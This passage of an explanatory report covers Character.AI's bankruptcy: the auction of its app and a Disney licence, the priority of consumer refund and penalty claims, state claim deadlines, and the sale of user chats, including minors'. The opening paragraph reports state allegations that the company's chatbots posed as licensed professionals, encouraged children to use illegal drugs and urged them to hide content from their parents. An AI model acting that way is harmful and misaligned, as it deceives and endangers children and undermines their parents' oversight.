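Several states began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's death by suicide. They found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) alleges that the chatbots posed as licensed professionals and encouraged children to use illegal drugs and hide content from their parents.

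On October 14, a coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. They asked for safety and privacy protections in any sale and reserved the right to challenge a sale or a bankruptcy plan. A notice of this kind does not claim a sum of money.

The company held an auction in December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the app, with an offer worth more than $32 million. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Only $24.7 million of the bid for the app is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Even if Disney pays entirely in cash, the total of $44.7 million is less than the company's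 reported debts, before subtracting the cost of the bankruptcy and any further losses. The bankruptcy court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

Consumers owed refunds would have to compete with other creditors for that money. US bankruptcy law puts secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy ahead of ordinary debts, which include most consumer refunds. In a liquidation, penalties that don't compensate anyone are generally paid last. If the company in the invented case went bankrupt with $20 million left for $100 million of ordinary debts, the $1.62 million refund claim would bring in $324,000, or $12 for each $60 subscription, and the $135 million penalty would bring in nothing.

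The states probably couldn't recover the difference from the buyer. According to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character Technologies is seeking to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as bankruptcy law allows. A state could still sue the buyer over anything the chatbots do after the sale.

Bankruptcy doesn't stop an agency from suing to enforce consumer protection law, but the agency has to collect any money through the bankruptcy court. Government agencies normally have 180 days from the filing to submit a claim, which in this case gives the states until about April 10, 2027. If calculating an exact sum would delay the bankruptcy too long, the court can estimate the claim. An agency may therefore recover more by submitting a rough figure on time, if it can explain that figure, than by submitting a precise one after the company has distributed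 its assets.

Character.AI's plan to sell users' private chats could also affect the evidence. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) announced that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, which would cover chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reported the states' objection that a buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data.

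Character Technologies has since said that it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. That would protect the children's privacy, but the states would need some of those records to count how often the chatbots misbehaved with children. The states could ask the court to have an independent custodian store a sealed copy of the children's chats, with names removed, before anyone deletes them.
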